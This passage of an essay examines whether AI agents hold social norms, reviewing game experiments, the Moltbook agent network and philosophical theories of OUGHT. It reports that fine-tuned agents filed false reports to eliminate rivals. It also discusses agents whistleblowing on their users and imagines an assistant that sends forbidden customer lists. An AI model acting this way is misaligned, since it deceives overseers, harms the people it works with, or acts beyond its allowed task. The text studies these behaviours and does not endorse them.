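A researcher could first measure how much an agent values points by letting it take a longer route to save them. If it regularly walks five extra steps to save one point, but no more, then giving up four points to punish someone is equivalent to walking 20 extra steps. The researcher could then check whether the agent gives up four points to punish a rule-breaker, and whether it refuses to give up the same number to harm someone who has kept the rule. If the agent never takes the longer route to save points, its willingness to give them up for punishment shows very little.

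This procedure would not remove the text confound, because people write about saving money as well as about punishing cheats. But an agent that only repeated a familiar story of punishment would have no particular reason to punish less at exactly the price its earlier choices predicted.

### Rewards instead of punishments

The agents in these two experiments could only punish or do nothing. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, also let agents reward one another. Seven copies of a model played 15 rounds of a public goods game, in which each agent started a round with 20 tokens and chose how many to put into a common pool. If an agent contributed c tokens and the N members of its group contributed C in total, it ended up with

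20 − c + 1.6 × C / N.

In a group of seven, each contributed token produced 1.6 tokens for the group but returned only about 0.23 to the agent that contributed it. An agent therefore earned the most by free-riding, which means contributing nothing while others contributed.

Before contributing, each agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without. In the group with sanctions, everyone received another 20 tokens, which they could keep or spend. Each token spent either gave another member one token or took three away. The design follows Gürerk and colleagues' 2006 experiment with people.

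| Players | Average contribution (out of 20) | Share of free riders | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 29.5% | 0.88 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69.3% | 0.60 |

An agent counted as a free rider if it contributed five tokens or fewer. Several models that reason at length before answering cooperated poorly, and o1-mini's contributions collapsed over the rounds. All the models rewarded others more often than they punished them, whereas people did the opposite.

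Llama-3.3-70B agents had few offenders to punish because nearly everyone contributed generously. That doesn't explain why GPT-4o agents almost never punished, since they made large contributions only about half the time. They may have avoided punishing out of concern for the group's total earnings, because a punishment uses up one token and destroys three more, while a reward only moves a token from one member to another. The models in the earlier games may have seemed so punitive partly because they had no other way to respond to unfairness.

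A free rider in this game lowers the income of everyone in the group, so a member who punishes is not a third party and may be reacting to its own loss or trying to get larger contributions in later rounds. The game is better at ruling out instruction as the cause, because the prompts didn't mention any goal or norm. But they did tell each agent that it was in a "public goods game", and the agents that stopped cooperating often justified this with textbook ideas from game theory. When the researchers retold the game as a story to Llama-3.3-70B and o1-mini, Llama still cooperated and o1-mini still didn't, so the name alone doesn't explain the difference. All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results are weak evidence of what current models would do.

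### Using a community's beliefs as a forecast

To enforce a community's norms, an agent has to treat what the community's members believe is right as a standard for behaviour. In *Exploit or conform?*, Klingborg, Cimpeanu and Stewart (2026) tested whether three recent open-weight models use these beliefs as a standard for their own choices. The researchers described a game between two people and told the model what percentage of the wider community believed it was good to take "action 1", which meant cooperating.

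In one version, called the Snowdrift game, both players get $3 if at least one of them cooperates. Cooperating costs $1.50, or 75 cents each if both do it. If the other player cooperates with probability p, the expected earnings are

cooperating: 1.5 + 0.75p

defecting: 3p.

Defecting therefore pays better once p is above two-thirds.

When the prompt gave the percentage of the community that believed in cooperating but didn't explain why it mattered, the models generally cooperated less as that percentage rose. In the simplest version of the prompt, they cooperated least when it was between 65% and 90%, close to the point where defecting becomes advantageous. They seem to have used people's beliefs about what was good to predict what the other player would do, and then taken advantage of the cooperation they expected. The trend reversed when the prompt said that the person asking for advice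 cared about conforming to the community's beliefs.

A self-interested person might make the same calculation, and the experiment tested conformity rather than enforcement. But the reversal shows how much a prompt can change an agent's apparent respect for a norm. If an agent objects to violations only after its instructions say that conformity matters, a researcher should not count the objection as spontaneous.

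### Reporting rivals

Companies that run online platforms often rely on users to report violations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, studied what happens when the users are competing AI agents. In one simulation, agents wrote advertisements and competed for the votes of simulated readers. In another, chatbots competed in pairs to give the better answer. In the third, agents fished in a lake whose stock could collapse. The prompts listed the norms and instructed agents to follow them, and agents could report any others that didn't. In the simplest system, a single report removed the reported agent, which then earned nothing for the rest of the simulation.

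Half the agents in each simulation were unreliable. The researchers made some of these by training a model further on bad medical advice and insecure code unrelated to the simulations. For comparison, they trained the other half of the agents on good advice and secure code.

The badly trained agents broke the norms more often and abused the reporting system. In the advertising and chatbot simulations, they filed so many false reports that the system removed good agents nearly as fast as bad ones. Some reasoned explicitly that they could use reports to eliminate competitors, which none of the well-trained agents did. But in the fishing simulation, the badly trained agents' reports were mostly accurate.

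Ye and Steinhardt explain the difference by what the agents stood to gain. An advertiser benefits when any rival is removed, honest or not, while a fisher benefits especially from removing whoever is taking too many fish, usually the agent that broke the rules. An agent can therefore report accurately out of pure self-interest, so accuracy is poor evidence that it cares about the rule.

The restraint of the well-trained agents is more informative. They too would have gained from getting rid of honest advertisers, but a much smaller share of their reports was false, which competitive gain alone doesn't explain. Yet they may only have been truthful, as their extra training on good advice would encourage, without minding that others' advertisements were deceptive.

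The prompts also strongly influenced whether agents reported at all. In early trials of the chatbot simulation, agents rarely reported their opponents, even for obvious violations. The researchers then added an instruction to consider whether the last opponent had broken any norms.

Evidence of third-party punishment in people and animals is convincing when a bystander acts unprompted, gains nothing, and gives something up. In these simulations, the prompt included an invitation to report, a successful report removed a competitor, and agents in the simplest system gave up nothing to report. A stricter test would include an observer that doesn't compete with anyone, make it give up some of a resource it has shown it values for each report, and omit the invitation.

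Ye and Steinhardt were mainly trying to design a system that works even when some reporters are dishonest. Their most robust version gives each agent a reputation based on its number of valid reports, v, and false reports, f:

reputation = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k × f(f + 1)/2).

Each agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and the parameter k sets how severely the system penalizes false reports. If k is 3, one false report lowers a new agent's reputation to 1/3 and a second lowers it to 1/6. The system checks an accused agent only when its accusers' combined reputations reach 2/3, so a new agent that has made one false report can no longer trigger a check alone. The researchers compared five systems across 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, and this one came first or second in 11.

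Such a system could maintain a normative regularity, in Westra and Andrews's sense, even among agents that report only for their own benefit.

### Complaints on an agent-only social network

The agents in these simulations responded to situations that researchers had set up. Researchers can observe less scripted behaviour on Moltbook, which *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes as similar to Reddit but open only to AI agents. Moltbook launched in January 2026, and many of its members run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a language model carry out tasks for its owner and check Moltbook at regular intervals.

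Feng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *MoltNet*, studied how agents reacted to a flood of spam. On 9 February 2026, 96% of all new posts were machine-readable messages for trading a token called mbc-20. In 160 communities unrelated to such trading, the researchers found 886 posts discussing the flood, of which 305 were complaints. Sixty communities discussed the spam without having received any, and half of them produced at least one complaint. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents actively enforce norms, even across community boundaries.

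This resembles protest by uninvolved bystanders, but the spam may have affected the agents themselves. One complained that its own feed was "90% JSON blobs" (blocks of machine-readable text). Spam can appear in an agent's feed even if it has not reached the agent's favourite community. The study also has no equivalent of the control condition in the daxing experiments, where the same action is not a mistake. Researchers could add one by comparing reactions to equally large floods of posts in communities that allow them and communities that forbid them.

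Manik and Wang (2026) report in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* that agents were more likely to reply with a warning when a post contained instructions. They identified both instructions and warnings by keywords, such as "run" or "must" in a post and "unsafe" or "don't do this" in a reply. But agents would talk more about safety in reply to a post about running a program than to one about the nature of memory, even if neither post broke a norm. Comparing replies to safe and dangerous instructions would be a better test.

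Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026) reached the opposite conclusion in *Form Without Function*, using a larger dataset. They found no evidence that agents enforce community norms, and only 1,084 of 6.7 million comments had received any downvotes. The studies disagree partly because they counted different things. Feng and colleagues counted complaints, which can leave the spammer no worse off. To show that these worked as sanctions, researchers would have to find that the complaints caused spammers to lose something or change their behaviour.

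Zhang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Repair — or Just Reply?*, examined what happened after one member of an online community challenged another. In five pairs of similar communities, the challenged author returned to the discussion 40.9% of the time on Reddit and 1.2% of the time on Moltbook. Their method of finding challenges was less accurate on Moltbook. Correcting for this narrowed the gap in how often challenges got a reply, but did not close it. Only four of 1,005 challenges on Moltbook led to a full exchange in which the author returned and dealt with the criticism.

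Much of this seems due to the platform. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues varied whether a model could see criticism of its comment. GPT-5.4 tried to repair the comment about 41% of the time when it could see the criticism and about 8% when it couldn't. An uncritical comment of the same length had almost no effect. An agent that ignores criticism on Moltbook may therefore never have seen it.

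### What Moltbook had asked its agents to do

Agents on Moltbook regularly download instructions from the site. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, these included recommendations to upvote helpful posts, correct wrong ones and welcome newcomers. An agent that corrects another may therefore be following instructions rather than acting spontaneously. However, the researchers found that agents mostly ignored such advice unless it was an explicit step in the checklist they carried out at each visit.

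Owners add their own instructions, which can make an agent more or less likely to object to a violation. *How do AI agents talk about science and research?* (2026) notes that a standard OpenClaw file tells agents to "have opinions". *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) includes a prompt that tells an agent to avoid controversial positions and to disengage if another agent challenges it. An agent might therefore complain about spam because its owner wanted it to be outspoken, or recognise a violation but say nothing because it was told to avoid controversy.

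Young children in protest experiments don't receive instructions like these. To give an agent's protest similar weight, a researcher would need to know its full instructions and remove any that encourage or discourage criticism. Comparing base and post-trained versions of the same model would also help, since post-training could lead a model to object even without instructions to do so.

### Reporting the user

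An agent may also find that the person it works for has done something wrong. If a company asks an agent to summarise its accounts and the agent reports signs of fraud to a regulator, researchers call this whistleblowing. *Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026) cites *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) and 2015 work by Briggs and Scheutz on robots that can reject inappropriate instructions.

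Such a report would be better evidence in some ways than the reports in Ye and Steinhardt's simulations. The agent isn't competing with the company, and writing to the regulator goes beyond its assigned task. But post-training may have rewarded the model for refusing to help with wrongdoing, and news stories and films often show employees who discover fraud and alert the authorities. Fraud also has victims, so concern for them might explain the report without any commitment to a rule.

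Changing what the agent finds would help to separate these explanations. In one version, the accounts could show that an employee broke a company rule without harming anyone, for example by filing receipts in the wrong colour of folder. In another, the employee could do the same thing at a company without the rule. The prompt should neither praise integrity nor point out that the agent can send emails. If the agent mentioned the folders only where the rule existed, neither sympathy for a victim nor a general readiness to criticise would explain the difference. The agent might still think that pointing out errors was part of its job, so the researcher should also try a task that doesn't involve checking anyone's work.

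### Teaching newcomers

None of these studies provides good evidence that AI agents teach norms to newcomers. Moltbook's advice to welcome newcomers had little visible effect. In February 2026, the site did change new agents' behavior by limiting how much they could post and comment in their first 24 hours. New agents took 88% fewer actions on average on their first day, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues. But the site imposed these limits itself, so experienced agents didn't have to explain them.

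Researchers could easily get a language model to explain a rule to a newcomer, but this would prove little. Developers train chatbots to answer questions and give instructions, so the model may only be doing what it usually does. The model also gives up nothing by explaining the rule unless researchers limit its time or message length. A model that explains a rule to anyone who asks, including agents that already know it, would not clearly meet Caro and Hauser's definition of teaching.

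A better test could be modeled on the five-year-old boys who made newcomers replay stray marbles. A group of agents could first develop a harmless custom while working on a shared task, such as passing each item through a third agent before delivering it. The researcher would then add a newcomer that completes the task without following the custom. The researcher would tell the experienced agents to finish the task quickly and would not mention teaching or customs.

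If an experienced agent used some of its limited steps to send the newcomer back to redo the task, it would be correcting someone who had already succeeded. Nobody would have asked for the correction, and it would slow the group down. The researcher would also need a comparison group that had only fallen into the same routine, where no member had ever objected to a departure from it. An agent that corrected newcomers just as often in that group might be turning a habit into a rule, or might expect everyone to copy what it had seen before.

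## What theories of norm cognition require beyond behaviour

Suppose an experienced AI agent made a newcomer redo a finished job to follow a harmless custom, as the boys at the marble run did. Researchers would still disagree about whether the agent had an ought-thought, because they disagree about what an ought-thought requires beyond such a correction.

Animal behaviour can also have both moral and non-moral explanations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1964 experiment in which rhesus monkeys went without food after learning that taking it gave another monkey an electric shock. They may have cared about the other monkey, or they may have found its reaction harder to bear than hunger. Only the first explanation would make their restraint look moral.

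Theorists disagree about what norm cognition requires, as well as about how to explain particular behaviours. Westra and Andrews imagine a research programme that ruled out every explanation of some chimpanzee behaviour except that the animals represent a rule. This would satisfy theorists who think norms consist of rules in the mind. It would be irrelevant to those who think norms depend on a kind of feeling, and insufficient for those who also require self-reflection or shared goals. Experiments on AI agents face the same problem.

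### Reflection and shared goals

The philosopher Christine Korsgaard gives one of the most demanding accounts. She understands normative self-government as the capacity to examine the possible grounds of one's beliefs and actions, ask whether they are good reasons, and regulate oneself accordingly (Fleig-Goldstein, 2026, *Meta-Reflective Capacities, Normative Commitments, and Responsible AI*). On this account, the agent that sent the newcomer back would have to be able to ask whether "this is how we do it" is a good enough reason, and to stop if it decided it wasn't.

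Animals can't easily show that they reflect in this way. Language models write fluent reflections on request, but it is harder to tell whether those reflections affect what they do. An experimenter could test this by altering the agent's written reasoning halfway through, so that it concludes that the custom is pointless, and seeing whether the agent still sends newcomers back. If it does, the reasoning probably didn't influence the action.

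The psychologist Michael Tomasello emphasises shared intentionality, the ability to form goals and commitments with others. On this account, a child who corrects a playmate does so as one of "us", to uphold the game they are playing together. An agent that worked out a café's rule from red crosses would not meet this requirement, because it had no joint project with the other customers.

A researcher could test for this by letting some agents agree on a custom while others only observe it. If everyone in the first group later agreed to drop the custom, its members should stop correcting newcomers at once, even though their memory would still contain mostly examples of the old pattern. Agents that only continue a pattern should take longer to stop. But an immediate stop could also have another explanation, because models tend to follow the latest message.

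### A norm system or a craft

Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich assume that norms are a natural kind, a category that exists in nature rather than one researchers drew for convenience. According to Westra and Andrews, theorists in this tradition usually claim that humans have a distinctive norm system. It includes mechanisms for learning local norms, such as a tendency to learn from prestigious people, and a motive to follow and enforce them for their own sake.

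This account makes a claim about how the mind is organised, so correct behaviour alone can't satisfy it. Training might happen to produce such a system in a neural network. If it did, practice with one type of norm should help with others, and disabling the system should impair performance on all of them. The models' uneven results across types of norm in NormGym don't suggest such a system, but this evidence is weak because rules about the shape of a queue also test spatial ability.

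Jonathan Birch proposes that all normative cognition goes back to mechanisms that evolved for making standardised tools. A toolmaker has to notice when a blade doesn't match the standard and then rework it. *From regularity to normativity* points out that, on Birch's view, normative attitudes are directed first at oneself and have no essential link with sanctions.

If Birch is right, tests of protest and punishment measure the wrong behaviour. A more informative test would be whether a coding agent reworks its own program to match a project's conventions when the program already runs and nobody will review it. The program must already run because otherwise the agent might rework it only to make it work, just as a toolmaker might rework a blunt blade only to make it cut.

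### Prediction and the feeling of obligation

Jordan Theriault and colleagues explain norms by prediction-error minimisation, the idea that the brain constantly works to reduce the gap between what it predicts and what it senses. In their theory, people tend to do what others expect of them, whatever those others do themselves, and they feel a distinctive sense of obligation when they conform. The theory distinguishes this sense of obligation from three other motives: the belief that others know better, the desire for praise, and one's own moral convictions.

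Language models also learn by reducing prediction errors, but this alone doesn't show that they meet the requirement. *From regularity to normativity*, which the philosopher Rémi Tison co-wrote, helps to explain why. It develops a related theory in which an organism can respond to a failed prediction either by revising it or by acting to make it come true. For example, someone whose blood sugar is lower than their body predicts eats something rather than just getting used to it.

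The same choice arises with other people. If everyone in a group takes a certain path to the food and one member wanders off it, the others can learn that people sometimes leave the path, or they can push that member back. In this theory, the push is a sanction and the prediction behind it is a normative attitude. The response depends on how confident the organism is in its prediction compared with the evidence against it, and on how easily the world can change.

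In pretraining, a model can respond to a mismatch between its predictions and the text only by changing its predictions. An agent that can act on others could also try to make their behaviour match its predictions, but nothing in next-token prediction gives it a reason to.

The theory accounts well for three-year-olds who object to harmless departures from a pattern they have seen only once. But it barely distinguishes wanting people to be predictable from thinking that they have done wrong. For example, a reader who stands in a library where everyone else sits is surprising but has done nothing wrong.

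### Two less demanding accounts

In *Naïve Normativity*, Andrews (2020) lists four abilities that a normative thinker needs: identifying agents, telling one's own group from others, learning the group's traditions, and responding to whether behaviour is appropriate. None of them requires thinking about what others believe. Andrews defines an "animal social norm" by three conditions: there is a pattern of behaviour in a community, individuals choose to conform to it, and they expect others to conform and to sanction those who don't.

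Andrews supports this low bar with examples of people who follow norms they can't explain. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich watched a Mapuche man add wood ash to corn before soaking it. When Henrich asked why, the man said it was the custom. The ash releases niacin, which prevents pellagra, a deadly disease, but the man didn't know this. A child who left out the ash would still be corrected. Korsgaard could reply that the man was at least capable of asking whether the custom made sense.

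Strong models in NormGym seem to come close to meeting Andrews's conditions. They distinguish groups by shirt colour, learn the local pattern and predict a penalty for breaking it. But Andrews also distinguishes between a left-handed person who switches hands because spiral notebooks are awkward and one who switches because people disapprove. Only the second is dealing with a social norm. In NormGym, the software imposes the penalties and the other customers do nothing, so the newcomer's situation is more like the first person's.

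Westra and Andrews think several of these theories may be right about some norms, but none is likely to be right about all of them. Their normative pluralism holds that the mechanisms vary between norms and between individuals. They also cite Daniel Kelly's distinction between internalising a norm, which happens automatically and brings a motive to enforce it, and avowing one, which means adopting it deliberately to regulate oneself.

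If pluralism is right, researchers studying AI should ask about one norm at a time. A model might avoid insults because of post-training, follow a filing rule because the rule is in its prompt, and match the tone of a chat by imitation. Researchers could learn little about one of these cases from evidence about another. However, pluralism doesn't specify which mechanisms are enough for an ought-thought, so a researcher who found an unfamiliar mechanism in a model would still have to decide whether it was enough.

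### Did developers leave normative attitudes out?

Three recent accounts deal with AI directly. In a paper listed on PhilPeople, Tison and Tadeusz Zawidzki argue that language models lack proper normative attitudes, and that this explains many of their weaknesses in understanding other people and in monitoring their own thinking. When we say that somebody believes the shop is open, we are predicting where they will go, but we may also be justifying what they did or holding them to what follows from the belief. Similarly, monitoring one's own thinking involves both tracking it and correcting it by shared standards.

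They say no technical obstacle prevents developers from giving models normative attitudes. In their view, developers have left this gap because such attitudes would give models something like the ethical and political status of persons, which conflicts with using them as tools.

This combines a claim about what models lack with a claim about why, and evidence for one doesn't establish the other. A model might lack normative attitudes because nobody knows how to produce them. Some developers also seem to have tried to build in part of what Tison and Zawidzki describe. In Constitutional AI, a training method from 2022, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Fleig-Goldstein describes this as something like an internalised conscience. Tison and Zawidzki could reply that the developer chose the principles, and that the model has no recognised right to hold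 anyone else to them.

In *Mindshaping and AI*, Dorsch (2025) suggests that a social robot raised within human norms might come to regulate itself by them, but warns that trying to cultivate moral responsibility in machines could destabilise our moral practices. That risk gives developers a reason to hold back, but it isn't evidence that they have held back for that reason.

*Asymmetric Communication* (2026) denies that developers could build in the missing element. It treats normative standing as a status that people confer on one another by keeping track of what each has committed to and is entitled to say. People assess a model's outputs as part of this scorekeeping, but the model doesn't keep score itself. On this view, no test of the model's abilities could establish its standing. But experiments can still address whether an agent can think that something ought to be done, which is a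 separate question from whether people treat it as answerable.

### A test of commitment

Fleig-Goldstein wants a test of commitment to norms that doesn't require finding beliefs inside a model. The proposal starts from resource-rationality, which means doing as well as one's limits allow. If C stands for a system's limits, S(C) for the strategies possible under those limits, and V(s) for how well a strategy s serves a goal in a given environment, the system should use

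the s in S(C) that makes V(s) highest.

The experimenter then changes the limits from C to C′, for example by reducing the system's memory. If the system switches to the best strategy in S(C′), it shows what Fleig-Goldstein calls a meta-reflective capacity towards the goal. Fleig-Goldstein claims this capacity is necessary and sufficient for a normative commitment to the goal.

The change has to make success harder or easier. Someone who does equally well on an exam with 45 minutes instead of an hour has adapted to a new limit, but doing equally well when the paper is a different colour requires no adaptation. The test therefore requires more than robustness, which usually means coping with any change in circumstances.

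Commitments come in degrees. One vegan eats meat when nothing else is available, another only when starving on a desert island, and a third would rather die. Fleig-Goldstein compares two commitments by the sets of conditions under which they fail. If F(A) and F(B) are these sets for systems A and B, then A is more committed than B when

F(A) ⊂ F(B),

meaning that A fails only in conditions where B also fails, and B fails in others as well. Many pairs have no ranking. A vegan who gives in only to hunger and one who gives in only to social awkwardness are neither more nor less committed than each other.

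Two vegans who both eat meat on the island may also differ. One thinks eating it is wrong but gives in, while the other thinks veganism has an exception for survival. Fleig-Goldstein argues that training in self-control might lead the first to refuse the meat but would make no difference to the second. This difference could distinguish breaking a rule from following a rule that has an exception, without relying on what either person says.

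In NormGym, a researcher could apply the test by shortening the newcomer's memory after it had learned the rule. A newcomer committed to the rule might write itself reminders or take a longer route it knew was safe. One without this capacity would just break the rule more often. Repeating the change with the errand as the only goal would show whether the newcomer adapts specifically to keep the rule.

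Fleig-Goldstein's own evidence about language models is thinner, and it comes from two models that are long out of date. GPT-3 often accepted a user's false correction that 3 + 3 = 7, while GPT-4 refused. Fleig-Goldstein takes this as a sign that GPT-4 gave up its general strategy of deferring to the user and put truth first. But later training may instead have given GPT-4 a fixed habit of sticking to its arithmetic answers.

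More basically, the test doesn't distinguish norms from other goals. The experimenter chooses the goal, and any system that pursues it resourcefully enough passes. Fleig-Goldstein accepts that a smart toaster would be committed to toasting if it fetched bread from the bread box whenever it had none to toast, and ordered more online when the box was empty. A system that recycles only as a means of deceiving people would also be committed to recycling.

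These may be commitments in some useful sense, but the toaster needn't think that bread ought to be toasted, or find fault with a toaster that stops toasting. Fleig-Goldstein quotes the philosopher Akeel Bilgrami's view that being committed includes being ready to criticise oneself, or accept criticism, after falling short. A system can persist without this readiness. The test is therefore better evidence of how firmly a system holds to a rule than of whether it regards the rule as a norm.

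### Appropriateness as pattern completion

*A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) narrows the gap between people and models by describing the human mind as containing something like a language model that has already absorbed a culture. In this theory, people act by completing patterns, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

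The theory aims to explain five features of human norms: they depend on context, their content is largely arbitrary, people mostly follow them automatically, they can change quickly, and sanctions maintain them. Many earlier theories explain such features by assuming that individuals maximise a reward that the theorist must specify in advance. The theories the paper challenges include the berry game, in which co-author Raphael Köster's team rewarded agents for punishing.

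Leibo and colleagues distinguish explicit norms, which people can state, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone. They compare following an explicit norm to a model using what is in its context, and following an implicit norm to a model using what it learned in training. Researchers could test this by giving one agent a rule in its prompt, training another on examples of the same rule, and then giving both a distracting second task. If the theory is right, the trained agent should follow the rule more reliably.

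They argue that their theory is simpler than its rivals because it needs no reward. But it starts with a mind that already contains a huge amount of culture, and they acknowledge that it explains less about how culture began or how children acquire it. Its simplicity depends on whether one counts what the model learned in advance.

The theory also has trouble with things that most people do even though they are forbidden. In a library where whispering is common but unwelcome, a person such as I whispers. Leibo and colleagues can appeal to a separate pattern, in which others frown at whispering. That would explain why someone expects a frown, but not obviously why someone might think the frown is deserved or the rule is silly.

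### Where the three accounts disagree

If an agent continues a pattern from human text when it sends a newcomer back to follow a custom, Leibo and colleagues have no reason to call the correction fake, because they think human behaviour arises in much the same way. The text confound still matters to them, but only as a question about how general the learned pattern is. Tison and Zawidzki would require the agent to regulate itself and others in light of what is correct, which they think current models don't do. Fleig-Goldstein would change the agent's limits to see how far it adapted.

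Comparing a model before and after post-training could help decide between Leibo's view and Tison and Zawidzki's. If pretraining on a culture supplies the norm cognition that people have, a base model that plays a member of a community should already apply that community's rules to new cases and correct itself as well as others. If normative attitudes require something that developers have chosen to leave out, neither model should do this reliably. Fleig-Goldstein's test would be useful because a base model that only acts out familiar scenes should do worse when the usual way of keeping or enforcing the rule stops working.

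Leibo and colleagues seem right that learning from culture can't disqualify a model from having norm cognition, since Heyes makes a similar case about children. But the general mechanism that Leibo and colleagues propose could produce either a system that cares whether a rule is kept or one that only describes what people do about the rule. Tison and Zawidzki are right to look for self-regulation, but we need experiments to find out whether a particular model has it, whatever its developers intended.

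### Having the concept OUGHT

Philosophers write OUGHT in capitals when they mean the concept rather than the word. On a conceptual role account, a concept is the concept it is because of the part it plays in thinking. Someone with the concept AND, for example, is ready to infer "it is wet" from "it is cold and wet". OUGHT is linked to decisions and criticism as well as to other beliefs. If I conclude that I ought to return a book, this should count in favour of returning it when I decide what to do. If I conclude that you ought to have returned it and had no excuse, I have grounds for criticising you.

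A system can sort actions correctly without either link. For example, an office assistant could work for a company that forbids sending customer lists to outsiders. It could correctly log every action, its own and its colleagues', as "allowed" or "forbidden", but choose what to do by a separate process that considers only speed. If emailing the list to a supplier were the fastest way to finish a job, it would email the list and write "forbidden" in the log. If a colleague did the same, it would write "forbidden" again and carry on. Replacing the two labels with "blue" and "green" would change nothing else about its behaviour.

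*Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, criticises existing evaluations of models' moral competence for concentrating on whether the models' judgments match those of humans. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* distinguishes understanding which reasons support an action from being disposed to act on them, and notes that either can occur without the other.

A small model in NormGym learned to judge others' moves but broke the rule itself on every errand it ran. It resembles the assistant, though it may just have lacked the skill to act on its judgments.

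People also do things they know are wrong, so the verdict has to influence what they do but doesn't always have to decide it. A person who takes a forbidden shortcut may hesitate, hide it, make excuses or accept a rebuke, and may give up the shortcut if the alternative becomes a little easier. The assistant in the example does none of this, and it switches to the permitted route only if that route becomes the fastest.

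### Finding out whether a verdict does any work

To test the assistant's behaviour, a researcher could change the verdict and leave everything else the same. Suppose the company announces that the rule now covers supplier lists but no longer covers customer lists, with no change to penalties, speed or the assistant's task. If the verdict guides the assistant, several things should change together: which files it sends, which colleagues it criticises, and what it tries to put right after a mistake. If the verdict is idle, only the log will change. The effect on the assistant's own choices is

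P(sends the file | verdict set to "allowed") − P(sends the file | verdict set to "forbidden").

For the assistant with the idle log, this difference is zero. The researcher has to set the verdict rather than just observe it, because training could have separately taught a model to call certain actions forbidden and to avoid them. The two would then occur together even though neither affected the other. As in tests of enforcement, the prompt shouldn't tell the assistant to obey the rule or report violations.

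Evidence from inside a model could also help. Researchers can train a probe, a simple program that tries to read information from the activity of the network's units. A probe might detect that the model has classified an email as forbidden, but it would work equally well on the assistant with the idle log, since the verdict has to exist somewhere for the assistant to write it down.

Changing the internal state that the probe found would be more informative. If switching it from "forbidden" to "allowed" made the model send the file and stop objecting when colleagues sent it, rather than changing only the log, the state would play part of the role of OUGHT. The researcher should also make equally large changes to unrelated states, because disturbing a network can alter its behaviour for many reasons.

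Fleig-Goldstein doubts that researchers will be able to find beliefs or desires inside models in the foreseeable future. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann found that probes meant to detect whether a model believed a statement failed after simple changes to the statement, such as adding "not". Later work found that such probes often don't carry over from one task to another. Even in a person's brain, it would be hard to find the thought that the dog is on the mat, and harder still to tell whether the person believed it, wanted it to be true or dreaded it.

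These are good reasons to distrust a claim to have found an ought-thought with a single probe. A probe for "forbidden" should at least work on "not forbidden" and on rules the model has only just learned. But the test described here only has to show that changing a particular state changes the model's choices and criticisms. That is a weaker requirement than reading a belief, and behavioural tests can check the result.

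A verdict that guides action could still mean "this gets punished" rather than "this is wrong". A researcher could separate the two by punishing the wrong agents, for instance by having a faulty monitor fine a colleague who had kept the rule. A system that tracks only punishment should start avoiding whatever the colleague did, whereas a system with something closer to OUGHT should be able to treat the fine as the mistake. It should also be able to take the colleague's side even when the monitor can't fine the system for doing so, much as three-year-olds defended a puppet against an unjustified scolding.
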